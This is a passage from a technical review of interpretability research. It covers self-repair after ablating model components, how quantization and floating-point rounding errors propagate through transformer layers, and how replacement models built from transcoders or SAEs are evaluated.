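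Rushing and Nanda found that a few neurons can account for much of the self-repair. In Llama-7B, whose MLPs have 11,008 neurons each, a single neuron in the last MLP made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. In Pythia-160M, the top neuron usually lowered the correct token's logit in the clean run and lowered it less after the ablation. These neurons vary between prompts, and none was among the ten most important on more than 16% of tokens. Rushing and Nanda suspect that about 40% of the neurons change slightly, in directions that largely cancel, so choosing the strongest neuron after the fact probably exaggerates its role.

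The repair varies just as much. For the same head, it ranged from almost nothing to more than the whole direct effect. When it exceeded the direct effect, the ablation improved the prediction. For some heads in Pythia-410M, the direct effect showed no clear relation to the change in the logit. An average such as the 70% in Chinchilla therefore can't be used to correct the result for a single token.

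### Counterweights that are already active

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that the apparent backup in self-repair is often a component that was already opposing the removed signal. The name "self-repair" instead suggests a backup that switches on when something fails.

They studied true-or-false judgements in four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In each model, one or two MLP neurons, which they call the core, carried 53% to 57% of the effect on the answer. Instead of deleting the core, they moved its activation in steps towards its value on a matching statement with the opposite truth value. The dose λ is 1 in the normal run, 0 at the midpoint, where the core no longer separates true from false, and −1 at the opposite value. At each dose they measured how much a later neuron or attention direction contributed to the margin between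 the right and wrong answers, and fitted a line:

contribution = own + γλ

When γ is negative, the later component counteracts the earlier one. One neuron in Mistral-7B has an own term of −0.39 and a γ of −0.40. It lowers the margin by 0.79 in the normal run, by 0.39 at the midpoint, and by about zero at the opposite value. A deletion experiment that landed at the midpoint would count the 0.40 difference as repair, even though the neuron follows the same linear relationship in all three cases.

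Of 81 directions that the core could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Ahmad and colleagues also tested GPT-2 small on indirect-object identification, a task in which the model must complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Seven of the ten heads within reach followed the line, all as counterweights, and earlier work had labelled five of them backups. The steepest slope was −0.89, compared with −0.13 for the next steepest, and belonged to a head already known to suppress whatever token the model is about to predict.

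A backup that switches on only when the main component fails does not correct a 5% error in that component, whereas a counterweight offsets the same fraction of a small error as of a large one, at least within the normal range of activations.

The result changes the explanation of self-repair more than its size, since Chinchilla's logits still fell by less than the direct effects predicted. It fits reduced erasure better than attention contributing more after an ablation. Ahmad and colleagues fitted a straight line at three doses and tested it at two more in between, where it explained 65% to 91% of the variance, depending on the model. Interpolating between neighbouring measurements fitted those points about four times better by their error measure, so the response is smooth and nearly straight, but slightly curved. The evidence is also limited to directions chosen for their links to words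 about truth and falsity, and they state that a component inactive in the clean run could still switch on under ablation.

The counterweights they found are also too weak to explain most of the repair elsewhere. By one of their estimates, these directions restored 6% to 11% of the lost margin in the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma, Qwen and Mistral, and 11% to 27% in the base versions. (Another of their calculations gives 17% to 25% for a single Gemma neuron.)

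*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues, 2026) breaks down the repair in GPT-2 XL on the indirect-object task by source. After the researchers removed the ten heads that contributed most to retrieving the right name, repair came to 0.97 logits. The suppressing heads accounted for 0.32 of this because they suppressed less, and the net response of all other heads and MLPs accounted for 0.51, which leaves about 0.14 for the final normalization. The 0.51 could include both counterweights and true backups, which this breakdown can't separate.

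The dose also helps explain why ablation results are noisy. A core neuron might have an activation of 3 on true statements and 1 on false ones. Setting it to 0 gives a dose of −2 on a true statement, well past the value for a false one. On a false statement it gives a dose of +2, which strengthens the correct signal. With resample ablation from the same task, the dose depends on whether the replacement comes from a true or a false statement.

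Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the response they checked to the final normalization. This is compatible with Rushing and Nanda's figure of 30%, because swapping an activation doesn't necessarily reduce the norm of the residual stream, whereas deletion tends to.

### When repair can be expected

Repair seems to depend on what an ablation removes as well as on how large the disturbance is. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) looked for heads in GPT-2 small that become more important after the removal of the three main heads that copy the name. Their method identified the eight known backups with an AUROC of 0.94. When they instead removed other sets of three heads, matched for depth, damage to the task and change in the output, the AUROC fell to 0.40, no better than chance. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026)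 reports a similar dependence on content in a vision model. A model may therefore not repair a rounding or reconstruction error the way it repairs an ablation, even if both change the activations by the same amount.

Self-repair can also happen with quantization. Gupta and colleagues rounded the weights of ten retrieval heads in Pythia-410M to 4 bits, with deliberately poor calibration. The heads' direct contribution fell by 1.70 logits, but the output fell by only 0.54.

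Self-repair on this task was much weaker in a larger model. When Gupta and colleagues ablated enough heads to remove 0.5 logits of direct effect, Pythia-410M restored about 0.55, slightly more than it had lost, while Pythia-12B restored only about 0.12. One reason is that the smaller model had about 1.1 logits of suppression to release, compared with 0.2 in the larger one. The trend may be specific to this circuit, since Chinchilla 7B repaired about 70% on factual prompts. Still, a compression method that looks harmless in a small model may do more damage in a large one.

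### Removing several components at once

If one component can compensate for another, removing both does more damage than the sum of their separate effects. Removing the three name-copying heads in GPT-2 small reduces the margin between the names by only 0.28, from 2.57. Gong and colleagues report that removing these heads together with their eight backups does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) also finds that ablating a whole group of connected heads does far more damage than the sum of ablating each head alone.

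The effect of removing several components together can also be much smaller than the sum of their separate effects. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Elastic-Depth Inference via Fixed-Prefix Layer Looping*, trained Accordion, a 24-layer model that can run each of layers 7 to 18 twice in a row. They removed only the writes from the second runs and measured the increase in loss, in thousandths of a nat per token.

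| Second runs removed | Joint effect | Sum of single effects | Joint / sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Layers 7, 8, 9 | 8.07 | 24.65 | 33% |
| Layers 10, 11, 12 | 3.61 | 19.79 | 18% |
| Layers 13, 14, 15 | 1.23 | 8.00 | 15% |
| Layers 16, 17, 18 | 0.25 | 0.86 | 29% |
| Layers 7, 11, 15 | 16.49 | 16.32 | 101% |
| Layers 8, 12, 16 | 15.81 | 15.27 | 103% |
| Layers 9, 13, 17 | 12.19 | 12.15 | 100% |
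| Layers 10, 14, 18 | 9.13 | 9.56 | 96% |

When adjacent layers are removed one at a time, their effects sum to three to six times the damage from removing them together. For layers spaced apart, the sum almost exactly matches the joint damage. Distance may not be the cause of this difference, because the groups contain different layers. Removing layers 9 and 10 together had 97% of the summed effect, but removing layers 10 and 11 together had only 47%.

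Training explains part of the pattern. Accordion was also trained to work without any second runs, and removing all twelve does less damage (13.38) than removing only those of layers 7, 11 and 15. But among the adjacent triplets, only removing layers 16 to 18 leaves a path the model was trained on, so that training can't explain the other three low ratios.

Two writes that partly cancel can produce a low ratio without any repair. Suppose they add 3 and −2 to a quantity, and the loss rises by the square of any change in that quantity. Removing the first write raises the loss by 9, removing the second raises it by 4, and removing both raises it by 1. Zhang and colleagues caution that their ratios alone don't establish a Hydra effect, which would require measuring how later writes change after each removal.

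### Estimating importance or harm one layer at a time

A small effect in a single ablation can mean that the component is unimportant or that others compensated for its removal. Comparing the ablation effect with the component's direct effect helps for late components, but not for early ones that work mainly through later layers. Gong and colleagues use a more informative test, which measures a candidate backup's ablation effect in the intact model and again with the main component already removed. If the candidate is a backup, its effect is larger in the second measurement. The test needs only two extra runs per candidate on each text, but the researcher must already know which main component to remove.

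Single ablations can still identify the most important components. Rushing and Nanda point out that a few components usually matter far more than the rest, so these often stay near the top of the ranking despite partial repair. Components near the cut-off are more likely to be misclassified. Rushing and Nanda suggest limiting artefacts by avoiding zero ablation or holding the normalization scale fixed. Shrinking a component's write by 10% and by 50% before removing it completely would show whether repair is proportional to the reduction.

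A single-layer test approximates one layer and measures the harm that remains after the exact later layers have responded. If those later layers are approximated too, the components that would have compensated may also be damaged, and pruning can remove them. Adding up the single-layer harms could then give a total that is too low, as with the heads in GPT-2 small, or several times too high, as with Accordion's adjacent layers. No general correction factor covers both cases, so tests have to approximate the layers together, first in small groups and then all at once, and compare the joint harm with the sum at each stage.

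## Adding up errors that every layer introduces, as in quantization and rounding

A quantized model stores each weight in only a few bits, so every layer computes something slightly different from the original. Floating-point rounding adds smaller errors, because a computer keeps only a fixed number of significant bits of each result. The error at layer 20 therefore combines new error from that layer with error from the 19 layers before it. The original model is still available, so a researcher can separate the two by running either version of a layer on either version of its input.

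### Separating propagated error from source error

Zhou and colleagues use this to split the error at every layer. Let F_l(h) = h + f_l(h) be the clean layer with its residual connection included, and F̂_l the quantized one. Their method compares two extra runs with the clean run:

- The clean layer on the corrupted input gives the propagated error, P_l = F_l(ĥ_l) − F_l(h_l).
- The quantized layer on the clean input gives the source error, ε_l = F̂_l(h_l) − F_l(h_l).

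Whatever P_l and ε_l leave unexplained is an interaction between the two. (The error recurrence at the start counts this interaction as part of the altered layer's response.)

Zhou and colleagues then square the lengths, sum them over all tokens and divide by the squared length of the clean stream. R_l is the squared relative error that enters layer l, and Q_l is the squared source error relative to the layer's clean output. G_l is the factor by which the clean layer changes R_l. Without the interaction and the overlaps between the parts, this gives

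R_(l+1) = G_l R_l + Q_l

G_l is a ratio of squared relative errors, so it differs from the plain gain g_l:

G_l = g_l² · ‖h_l‖² / ‖h_(l+1)‖²

If a layer lengthens the error by 5% and the stream by 10%, G is (1.05/1.10)², or about 0.91. The error has grown, even though a G below 1 looks like damping.

The table shows the recurrence over three layers that each introduce a relative error of 10%, so Q is 0.01. The relative error is the square root of R.

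| After layer | R at G = 1.5 | Relative error | R at G = 0.9 | Relative error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.0100 | 10.0% | 0.0100 | 10.0% |
| 2 | 0.0250 | 15.8% | 0.0190 | 13.8% |
| 3 | 0.0475 | 21.8% | 0.0271 | 16.5% |

At G = 1.5, the first layer's error supplies 47% of the final R, compared with 30% at G = 0.9.

The recurrence adds the squared lengths of the propagated and new errors, which is exact only if the two are at right angles. If the cosine between them at the third layer were 0.3, the final relative error in the first case would be 24.3% instead of 21.8%, and with a cosine of −0.3 it would be 18.9%.

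Some evidence suggests that this overlap is small. Chen and colleagues found that in Qwen3-32B, almost none of the opposition to the inherited error came from the weight errors themselves. But some methods calibrate each layer on the output of the already-quantized layers before it, which Xu describes as absorbing the inherited error into the fit. The new error may then correlate with the inherited one, so the dropped terms need checking.

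### Qwen3 at 3 bits

Zhou and colleagues applied the method to five Qwen3 models whose weights they had quantized to 3 bits with GPTQ, which uses sample text to choose the rounded weights. Propagated error was the largest share of the total in the early, middle and late thirds of every model. Source error was noticeable in the early layers and secondary after that.

In the 0.6- and 1.7-billion-parameter models, G stayed above 1 through much of the middle of the network. In the larger models, it was close to 1 or slightly below, apart from isolated peaks. These models also introduced less new error in most layers, so weaker amplification is only part of their advantage.

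Performance at 3 bits improves with size in the same way. The table gives the share of above-chance accuracy that each model kept, averaged over three types of task.

| Model | 4 bits | 3 bits | 2 bits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 70.8% | 30.6% | 6.3% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 80.7% | 44.2% | 3.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 95.4% | 72.4% | 2.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 95.9% | 81.2% | 2.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 98.1% | 87.9% | 8.4% |

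At 2 bits, model size no longer helps. The propagation measurements cover only the 3-bit models, so they don't show whether the larger models start to amplify errors at 2 bits or simply introduce too much new error.

Iterating the recurrence from the first layer reproduced the observed totals closely, explaining 98% of the variance in the logarithm of R on HellaSwag, a commonsense test, and 92% on the mathematics test GSM8K. This fit shows that the dropped terms rarely matter, though they did at some layers of the 8-billion-parameter model on GSM8K. But because G and Q come from the same runs as the totals, it doesn't show that G measured on one text or at one precision would predict the error at another.

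### Comparing models of different sizes

Zhou and colleagues also checked whether quantized models with smaller internal errors keep more of their task performance. They compared pairs of models that differed in one respect. When only the number of bits differed, the model with the smaller relative error kept more of its performance in 98.3% of pairs.

When model size differed, agreement depended on how the error was summarized. It was 88% to 89% using the channel (one coordinate of the stream) at the 25th, 50th or 75th percentile, but 47.7%, no better than chance, using a single ratio of total error energy to total signal energy.

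A few massive activations can dominate the single ratio and hide the errors in the other coordinates. They can also distort the propagation results, because G and the reconstructed totals are computed from energies summed over all coordinates. A layer that writes a massive activation can therefore have a G below 1 without correcting any error, and a layer that removes one can have a G far above 1. This could explain the isolated peaks in the larger models, but Zhou and colleagues do not test it. The main comparison has separate support, since the median channel's error was also lower in the larger models across most layers.

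### Error growth without damping

To test how much damping matters, Chen and colleagues rounded the weights of trained and randomly initialized versions of Qwen3-32B to NVFP4, a 4-bit format. Rounding changed the random weights about as much as the trained ones, yet the final error vector was 5.5 times as long in the random model, and 6.7 times as large relative to the residual stream. In OLMo3-7B, the factors were 20.2 and 3.7. Small weight errors therefore can't by themselves explain why quantized models work.

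In the random Qwen model, the change in each layer's write was almost exactly perpendicular to the inherited error. The error's length grew with layer number to the power 0.80. Equal, independent errors would give a power of 0.5, so the changes in the writes must have grown with depth. This growth would be expected if each layer responds to the inherited error with a change perpendicular to it, which lengthens the error without opposing it.

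They also intervened on the trained model in layers 17 to 48 of 64, turning each change in the write perpendicular to the inherited error while keeping its length. This raised the final relative error 2.94-fold. When they instead reversed every change that opposed the inherited error, the final relative error rose 8.41-fold. These interventions are stronger evidence for damping than the correlations because they measure the total error when damping stops.

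These averages leave out about 0.28% of token positions, or about three in a text of 1,000 tokens. At these positions, the quantized stream's length differed sharply from the original's, and damping no longer kept the two runs close. These positions sometimes caused output failures.

### Rounding avalanches

Rounding errors are so small that the number format affects how they spread. *Numerical Instability and Chaos* (Islam, Villarreal et al., 2026) adds perturbations of many sizes to the input embeddings of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and gpt-oss-20b. It describes an "avalanche" in the early layers, where a tiny perturbation either disappears completely or grows rapidly.

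Rounding can erase a tiny perturbation or enlarge it, because stored numbers have gaps between them. Between 1 and 2, neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers are about 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ apart. Adding 10⁻¹⁰ to a value in that range usually leaves the rounded result unchanged. About once in 1,200 times, it pushes the value past a rounding boundary, and the stored result changes by the whole gap, which is 1,200 times the original perturbation. Later operations spread this change to other coordinates, where it can push more values past rounding boundaries.

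Islam and colleagues distinguish three regimes by perturbation size. The sizes below are for Llama in 32-bit arithmetic.

| Regime | Size of perturbation | Effect on the final activation | Role of direction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Constant | Below about 10⁻¹⁰ | None, down to the last bit | Small |
| Chaotic | Around 10⁻¹⁰ and somewhat above | Rounding dominates | Small |
| Signal-dominated | For example 0.1 | The layers' real response dominates | Large |

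On one prompt, they found the largest perturbation that left the output unchanged along each of 4,096 directions. It averaged 9 × 10⁻¹¹ and varied little between directions, although the model's linear response to them ranged from almost zero to 615-fold. The regimes shift to larger perturbations with 16-bit numbers and to smaller ones with 64-bit numbers. The constant regime therefore comes from the limited precision of the arithmetic, unlike the much larger plateaus that MLPs create.

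These errors can be small even when they are described as "chaotic". Islam and colleagues report average ratios of output change to input change in the millions, with a median of zero, but the ratios are this large because the steps in the input are tiny. Over a whole series of steps, the final activation of Llama drifted by at most about 0.0001 on one set of prompts and 0.015 on another.

Averaging removes much of the effect. A single measurement of the response along the most sensitive direction was above 900-fold, but the average over 100 runs with slightly different added noise was near 600, close to the 615 that the Jacobian predicts. Measurements of gain therefore need either such averaging or perturbations well above the rounding scale.

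### From rounding error to a changed token

Even a very small error can change the output when the model's top two tokens are nearly tied. Islam and colleagues constructed such a tie and moved the input in steps of 10⁻¹⁰. The top token differed between neighbouring points about 16% of the time.

In *Demystifying Numerical Instability in LLM Inference*, Zhu, Thai and colleagues (2026) tracked rounding errors in ordinary use by comparing 16-bit runs with a 32-bit reference on the same tokens. They found that most GPU programs calculate in 32 bits internally, so the errors arise mainly when a program rounds its result to 16 bits to store it for the next one. Attention at each layer then receives new rounding error, error inherited from earlier layers, and error in the stored keys and values of earlier tokens (the KV cache).

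In Qwen3-14B, the mean squared error in the residual stream grew exponentially with depth. Zhu and colleagues interpret this as later layers multiplying early errors, but they did not normalize the error by the stream's norm. New rounding errors grow with that norm, so the squared error can rise exponentially even when layers neither amplify nor shrink earlier errors.

Their estimate of each layer's contribution also fits poorly with early amplification, since it assigns the first layers only a small share of the final error. But the estimate leaves out damping, so a direct test is more informative. Running early layers at lower precision and the rest at higher precision multiplied the final squared error by 1.3 to 3.9 across five models, but raised the share of changed answers by at most 0.23 percentage points.

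The next table shows how the final error relates to changed answers in Qwen3-14B, on 4,500 medical, legal and financial questions. TF32 rounds the inputs to matrix products more coarsely than FP32. HEAL, the method Zhu and colleagues propose, keeps much of the lost precision in a second 16-bit number.

| Arithmetic | Mean squared error before the output matrix | Answers that differ from the reference |
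| --- | --- | --- |
| BF16 | 1.3 × 10⁻³ | 8.03% |
| FP16 | 2.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.84% |
| TF32 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.11% |
| HEAL | 1.3 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.07% |
| FP32 | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.01% |

Zhu and colleagues describe a threshold below which the error is harmless. The effect looks more gradual in these figures, since moving from BF16 to FP16 cuts the squared error 50-fold but only halves the number of changed answers. A sharp threshold would be surprising because the gap between the top two tokens varies, and an answer hundreds of tokens long offers many chances for a near-tie. Once one token changes, the model continues from a different text. Many of the changes at higher precision came from questions for which the model already had no clearly favored answer.

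### Errors that build up over generated tokens

Errors in the KV cache can accumulate over tokens as well as layers. Muller, Bich and colleagues (2026), in *KVarN*, measured this in Qwen3-4B by processing a text in blocks and quantizing the cache after each one, so the model computed the keys and values for later blocks using a cache that already contained errors. The error in attention's output was larger than when they quantized the cache once, after processing the whole text, and it grew with the length of the text. A test that quantizes only at the end would miss this accumulation.

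Muller and colleagues also split each key's squared error into a part from its changed length and a part from its changed direction:

‖k − k̂‖² = (‖k‖ − ‖k̂‖)² + 2‖k‖‖k̂‖(1 − cos θ)

The largest cache errors came mostly from vectors having the wrong length. A length error would do little harm in the residual stream, because the next normalization would remove it, but attention multiplies the cached key directly by the query. If a key is 10% too long, an attention score of 10 becomes 11, and that token's weight relative to the others rises 2.7-fold. Correcting the worst 5% of the cache errors improved the output more than correcting the other 95%, even though the 95% accounted for more of the total squared error.

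### Looped models

A looped language model sends its activations through the same stack of layers several times. A stack of 24 layers run four times has an effective depth of 96, but every pass uses the same rounded weights. If the activations on successive passes are similar, the errors each layer introduces may be similar too, and could then add in the same direction instead of independently.

*LoopQ* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that the error in Ouro 1.4B, which makes four passes, grew from pass to pass and rose sharply near the transitions between them. *LoopQuant* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern layer by layer in two Ouro models with 4-bit weights and activations. With one standard quantization method, the relative error in the 1.4B model jumped after the first transition and stayed above 1.2 for several layers, which means the error vector was longer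 than the activation itself.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that the start of each pass amplifies inherited error. That is plausible, but they plot only relative error, which would also rise if the clean stream became shorter there. Running the clean layers on the corrupted input, as Zhou and colleagues do, would measure the amplification directly.

If errors keep growing, the first pass should need the most precision, and Fang and colleagues suggest that earlier errors may have a larger effect. Zhao and colleagues found the opposite in Huginn, which they ran with six passes. With an average of 6 bits per activation, their search chose 4 bits for the first three passes and 8 for the last three. Using this allocation instead of a uniform 6 bits in an existing quantization method reduced perplexity from 14.02 to 13.59 (lower is better). This suggests that later passes in Huginn correct some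 of the early error, or at least that late errors do more harm.

### Which results apply to other errors

The G and Q decomposition works for any approximation that leaves the exact layers available, including a sparse reconstruction. The measured values of G transfer less easily between approximations, because they describe the response to one error, and a layer can amplify errors in some directions and damp them in others.

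The response seems fairly consistent across types of quantization error. Chen and colleagues found nearly the same pattern of opposition across layers with three quantization methods, and whether they quantized the weights, the activations or both. These tests don't cover errors concentrated in a few meaningful features. In the chaotic regime, the effect of a rounding error depends much less on its direction, but errors from 3-bit weights or sparse reconstructions are far too large for that regime.

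The error a layer introduces also depends on direction, because a weight error affects the layer's output only to the extent that the activations align with it. Zhou and colleagues found that the same quantized weights produced more relative error on GSM8K than on HellaSwag or ordinary text, mainly because the GSM8K activations aligned more with the weight errors. Calibrating on general text can therefore underestimate the error on mathematics.

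Quantization errors affect a model's output less because they point in no particular direction. In Qwen3-32B, quantization turned the vector that enters the output matrix by 12.5 degrees on average, but the vector's angle to a typical token's output vector changed by only 0.16 degrees. An error of the same size that pointed straight towards one token's output vector would change the angle to that token by the full 12.5 degrees. For a randomly directed rotation, Chen and colleagues' theory predicts a reduction of about 90-fold, close to the measured 79-fold. Even with this reduction, the most likely token changed at 8% to 13% of positions, although average accuracy on six benchmarks fell by only 0.43 percentage points.

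## Judging a sparse reconstruction that replaces many layers

Interpretability researchers often replace parts of a model with simpler parts that they can read, and then study the simplified model. If they replace many layers at once, the resulting errors can change how the model works, so the findings may apply only to the simplified model.

### What the substitute replaces

An SAE reconstructs an activation from itself, while a transcoder predicts an MLP's output from the MLP's input, using a few active features at each token. A per-layer transcoder does this for a single MLP. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and writes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Swapping every MLP for transcoders gives a replacement model.

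In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split the weights instead. Their method, VPD, writes each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one matrices, each of which reads one direction and writes one direction. A small network predicts which of these components are needed at each token, and the rest can be switched off. In a four-layer model with 67 million parameters, a typical token needed about 205 of the nearly 10,000 components that were used at all.

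The usual score for one layer is the fraction of variance unexplained, which is the squared error divided by the variance of the true output. Even a score of 0.1 means the error is about a third as long as the typical variation in the output (√0.1 ≈ 0.32). The score comes from clean inputs, so it doesn't show how the substitute responds to errors from earlier layers. It also doesn't show whether the errors of different layers point the same way.

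In *Circuit Tracing* (Anthropic, 2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder with 10 million features on an 18-layer model. Its normalized reconstruction error averaged about 11.5% across layers, with 88 features active per token. Yet the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on only 50% of test prompts. These prompts were harder than average because they included only those where the original model predicted the correct token with less than 80% confidence.

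### Three evaluations

Let m be the original MLP at some layer, T its transcoder, x the clean input and x̂ the input in the altered model. The error in what the transcoder writes has two parts:

T(x̂) − m(x) = [T(x̂) − T(x)] + [T(x) − m(x)]

The first bracket is the transcoder's response to errors in its input, and the second is the source error. Bushnaq and colleagues compare three evaluations that include different parts of this sum.

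- **Single-layer**: the researcher replaces one MLP and leaves the others alone. One layer introduces a source error, and the original later layers respond to it.
- **Clean-input**: the researcher replaces every MLP, but each transcoder reads the stream saved from the original model. Every layer introduces a source error, and the first bracket is zero.
- **Error-propagating**: the researcher replaces every MLP, and each transcoder reads the altered stream. Both brackets count.

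The clean-input test therefore leaves out any growth or damping of errors by the MLPs. It isn't necessarily the easier test, because if a model's MLPs damp errors, transcoders that reproduce the damping could do better when errors propagate.

If they do much worse, the original MLPs might amplify these errors too, or the transcoders might respond to them in ways the MLPs would not. Running the original MLPs on the same corrupted inputs, as in the quantization experiments, distinguishes the two possibilities.

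A cross-layer transcoder gives errors an extra route. For example, if a feature computed from the residual stream at layer 3 has the wrong activation, it adds error directly to the MLP outputs of all later layers.

### What training under each protocol changes

Bushnaq and colleagues trained transcoders for all four MLPs of their small model under each protocol, with 8, 16 or 32 features active per token. The training target was the original model's output probabilities instead of its activations. The table shows how much each reconstruction raised the loss above the original model's 2.71 nats per token.

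| Reconstruction | Tested as trained | Tested differently |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Per-layer transcoders, clean-input training | 0.18 at best | 2.9–3.5 with errors propagating |
| Per-layer transcoders, error-propagating training | 0.32 at best | 1.6–2.2 with clean inputs |
| Per-layer transcoders, single-layer training | 0.13–0.19 | 0.56–0.99 with all four inserted |
| VPD components | – | 0.32–0.42 under all three protocols |

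An increase of 2.9 nats means the geometric mean probability of the correct token falls about 18-fold, so the clean-input transcoders are useless once errors propagate. Cross-layer transcoders showed the same pattern.

The transcoders in the second row got worse when they received the correct inputs, which is more surprising. Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that these transcoders had learned to compensate for the errors of earlier transcoders as well as to imitate the MLPs. A good score with errors propagating therefore does not show that each transcoder does what its MLP does.

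Single-layer training prevents this kind of cooperation, and its errors are close to additive. The single-layer figures are averages over the four layers, so multiplying them by four gives the sum of the separate increases, which is between 0.52 and 0.76. The joint increase is only somewhat larger, at 0.56 to 0.99. However, errors have little chance to compound over four layers, so this result is weak evidence about a model with 32.

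VPD was the most consistent method, though not the best in every test. With 16 active features, clean-input transcoders raised the loss by about 0.23 in their own test, while VPD raised it by about 0.42. Bushnaq and colleagues think VPD was consistent because it was trained with many random and adversarial combinations of components switched off, and because it keeps the model's own architecture.

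This explains why VPD tolerates different inputs, but not why replacing one MLP raises the loss about as much as replacing four. If the errors simply added, replacing one layer should raise the loss about a quarter as much. In another test in the same paper, the researchers switched off unneeded components in all 24 weight matrices, including those in attention, and the loss rose by only 0.23. The two tests may differ in other ways, but the results are consistent with errors in different parts of VPD partly offsetting each other too.

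Bushnaq and colleagues also tested VPD's worst case by searching for the most harmful way to partly switch off components that VPD had marked as unneeded. The KL divergence from the original output was 0.83 after 20 steps of the search and 40 after 320 steps. They note that complete robustness to such a search would not necessarily be desirable, but the result shows that partly switching off some combinations of "unneeded" components can change the output greatly.

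### Reconstruction error and output quality can disagree

Errors of equal length can change the model's output by very different amounts, so the method with the smallest reconstruction error may not preserve the output best. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, found such a case in Gemma 3 4B when they compared transcoders with the original MLP, keeping only the MLP's most active neurons at each token.

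Without any correction, the pruned MLP did badly on both reconstruction error and KL divergence. It left more than 100% of the variance unexplained, which is worse than always predicting the average output. Training one linear map to adjust its output brought the KL divergence below that of the transcoders, although the reconstruction error was still much higher. Adding more trainable terms lowered the reconstruction error further but didn't improve the KL divergence. The same advantage on KL divergence appeared in other models.

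They conclude that some of what transcoders capture doesn't affect the model's behaviour. The comparison isn't quite fair, because they trained the linear map partly on KL, while transcoders are normally trained only on reconstruction. Experiments by Bushnaq and colleagues show that the training objective can matter a lot. A transcoder with a similar correction trained on KL would make a fairer comparison.

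A third measure, the replacement score, gives yet another ranking. It is the share of influence, in a graph of how features affect one another, that reaches the output without passing through reconstruction errors. The pruned neurons scored worse than the Gemma Scope transcoders, a public set for the Gemma models, but no worse than another type of transcoder with a fixed number of active features.

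*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), describes an extreme case of variance that doesn't matter. Braun and colleagues found in 2024 that the highest-variance direction at one point in a model had no functional effect after the first token. An SAE trained on reconstruction still used 593 features to represent it, while one trained on the model's output used two.

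*DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) trained each transcoder separately, only to reconstruct the output of one MLP in FLUX.1 [schnell], a model that generates an image by removing noise in four steps. The model's early blocks each have one MLP for image tokens and another for text tokens. *DifFRACT* replaced all 32 MLPs in the first 16 blocks with transcoders, without correcting for reconstruction errors, and compared the final results on 512 prompts.

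The unexplained variance was 4% to 30% for the image MLPs and 0.1% to 1.1% for the text MLPs. The final latents (the compressed images, before decoding into pixels) had an average cosine similarity of 0.78 with the originals. If the two have equal length, the relative error is 66%. The new images kept the overall composition, object placement and style, but differed in textures, small objects and sharp edges.

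So a large numerical error can leave the main content intact. Replacing all 32 MLPs is also a milder test than it sounds, because 41 of the model's 57 blocks still ran unchanged, although the errors passed through the network four times. The cosine would be easier to judge next to a baseline, such as the similarity between images generated from two different prompts and the same starting noise.

### Error nodes and exactness on one prompt

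Errors compound across the layers of the replacement model, so Ameisen and colleagues also build a local replacement model for each prompt, which matches the original model exactly on that prompt. Mazur and colleagues build the same kind of model for images and describe the three substitutions involved.

1. Each MLP becomes its transcoder plus a fixed vector, the reconstruction error that the transcoder made on this prompt.
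2. Attention still moves information between tokens, but with the attention weights saved from the original run.
3. Normalization divides by the value saved from the original run instead of computing it again.

The fixed vectors appear in the graph as error nodes, which have outputs to later features but no inputs from earlier ones. With attention and normalization frozen, the only remaining nonlinearity is the threshold at which each feature switches on. The input to every feature is then an exact sum of contributions from earlier features, error nodes and the prompt's tokens.

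The local replacement model matches the original by construction, however good or bad the transcoders are. Suppose every transcoder always outputs zero. Each error node then contains the MLP's entire output, and the local replacement model still reproduces the original activations and probabilities. But the outputs of its substitute MLPs no longer change with their inputs, so they remove none of an injected error, even if the original MLP would have removed 30% of it.

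Even the exact match holds only up to rounding error. When Mazur and colleagues used their local replacement model for the last of the four denoising steps, the final output was almost identical to the original. When they used it for the first step, the cosine similarity between the two outputs was 0.985, because rounding differences passed through three more steps of the original model.

Error nodes can also leave part of the model's computation unexplained. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, a request to write malware was disguised with scrambled spelling and capitals. Almost all the nodes at the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph couldn't show where the features behind the model's refusal came from. Freezing attention also leaves out the reasons the model attends to particular words. For the text "Aunt Sally … Aunt", the graph shows that the earlier "Sally" leads to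 the prediction "Sally", but not why the model attended to that word.

Shi and colleagues report that when Marks and colleagues (2025) removed the SAE error nodes on the residual stream from their feature circuits, this severely disrupted the model and limited how well the circuits could perform. Removing the error nodes on attention and MLP outputs did less harm.

The residual connection probably explains this. A poor reconstruction of an MLP's output corrupts only what that MLP adds to the residual stream and leaves the rest of the stream unchanged. An SAE on the residual stream reconstructs everything that earlier layers have written. If twelve such SAEs in a row each keep 90% of a component that no layer writes again, 28% of it is left at the end.

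### Agreement under perturbation

Researchers can only tell whether a local replacement model works like the original by disturbing both and comparing the changes. Ameisen and colleagues did this at single tokens of the 18-layer model by adding random directions, adding directions that features respond to, or changing the activity of earlier features. They consider the last of these the most realistic.

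One layer after the perturbation, the changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalized squared error of about 0.4. Predicting no change would give an error of 1, so the local replacement model's predictions are useful at this distance.

Agreement worsened with every further layer. The direction of the change drifted gradually, while its length could become badly wrong, especially with larger feature dictionaries. Per-layer transcoders agreed in direction about as well. The largest ones started with a lower squared error, but it grew slightly faster after several layers.

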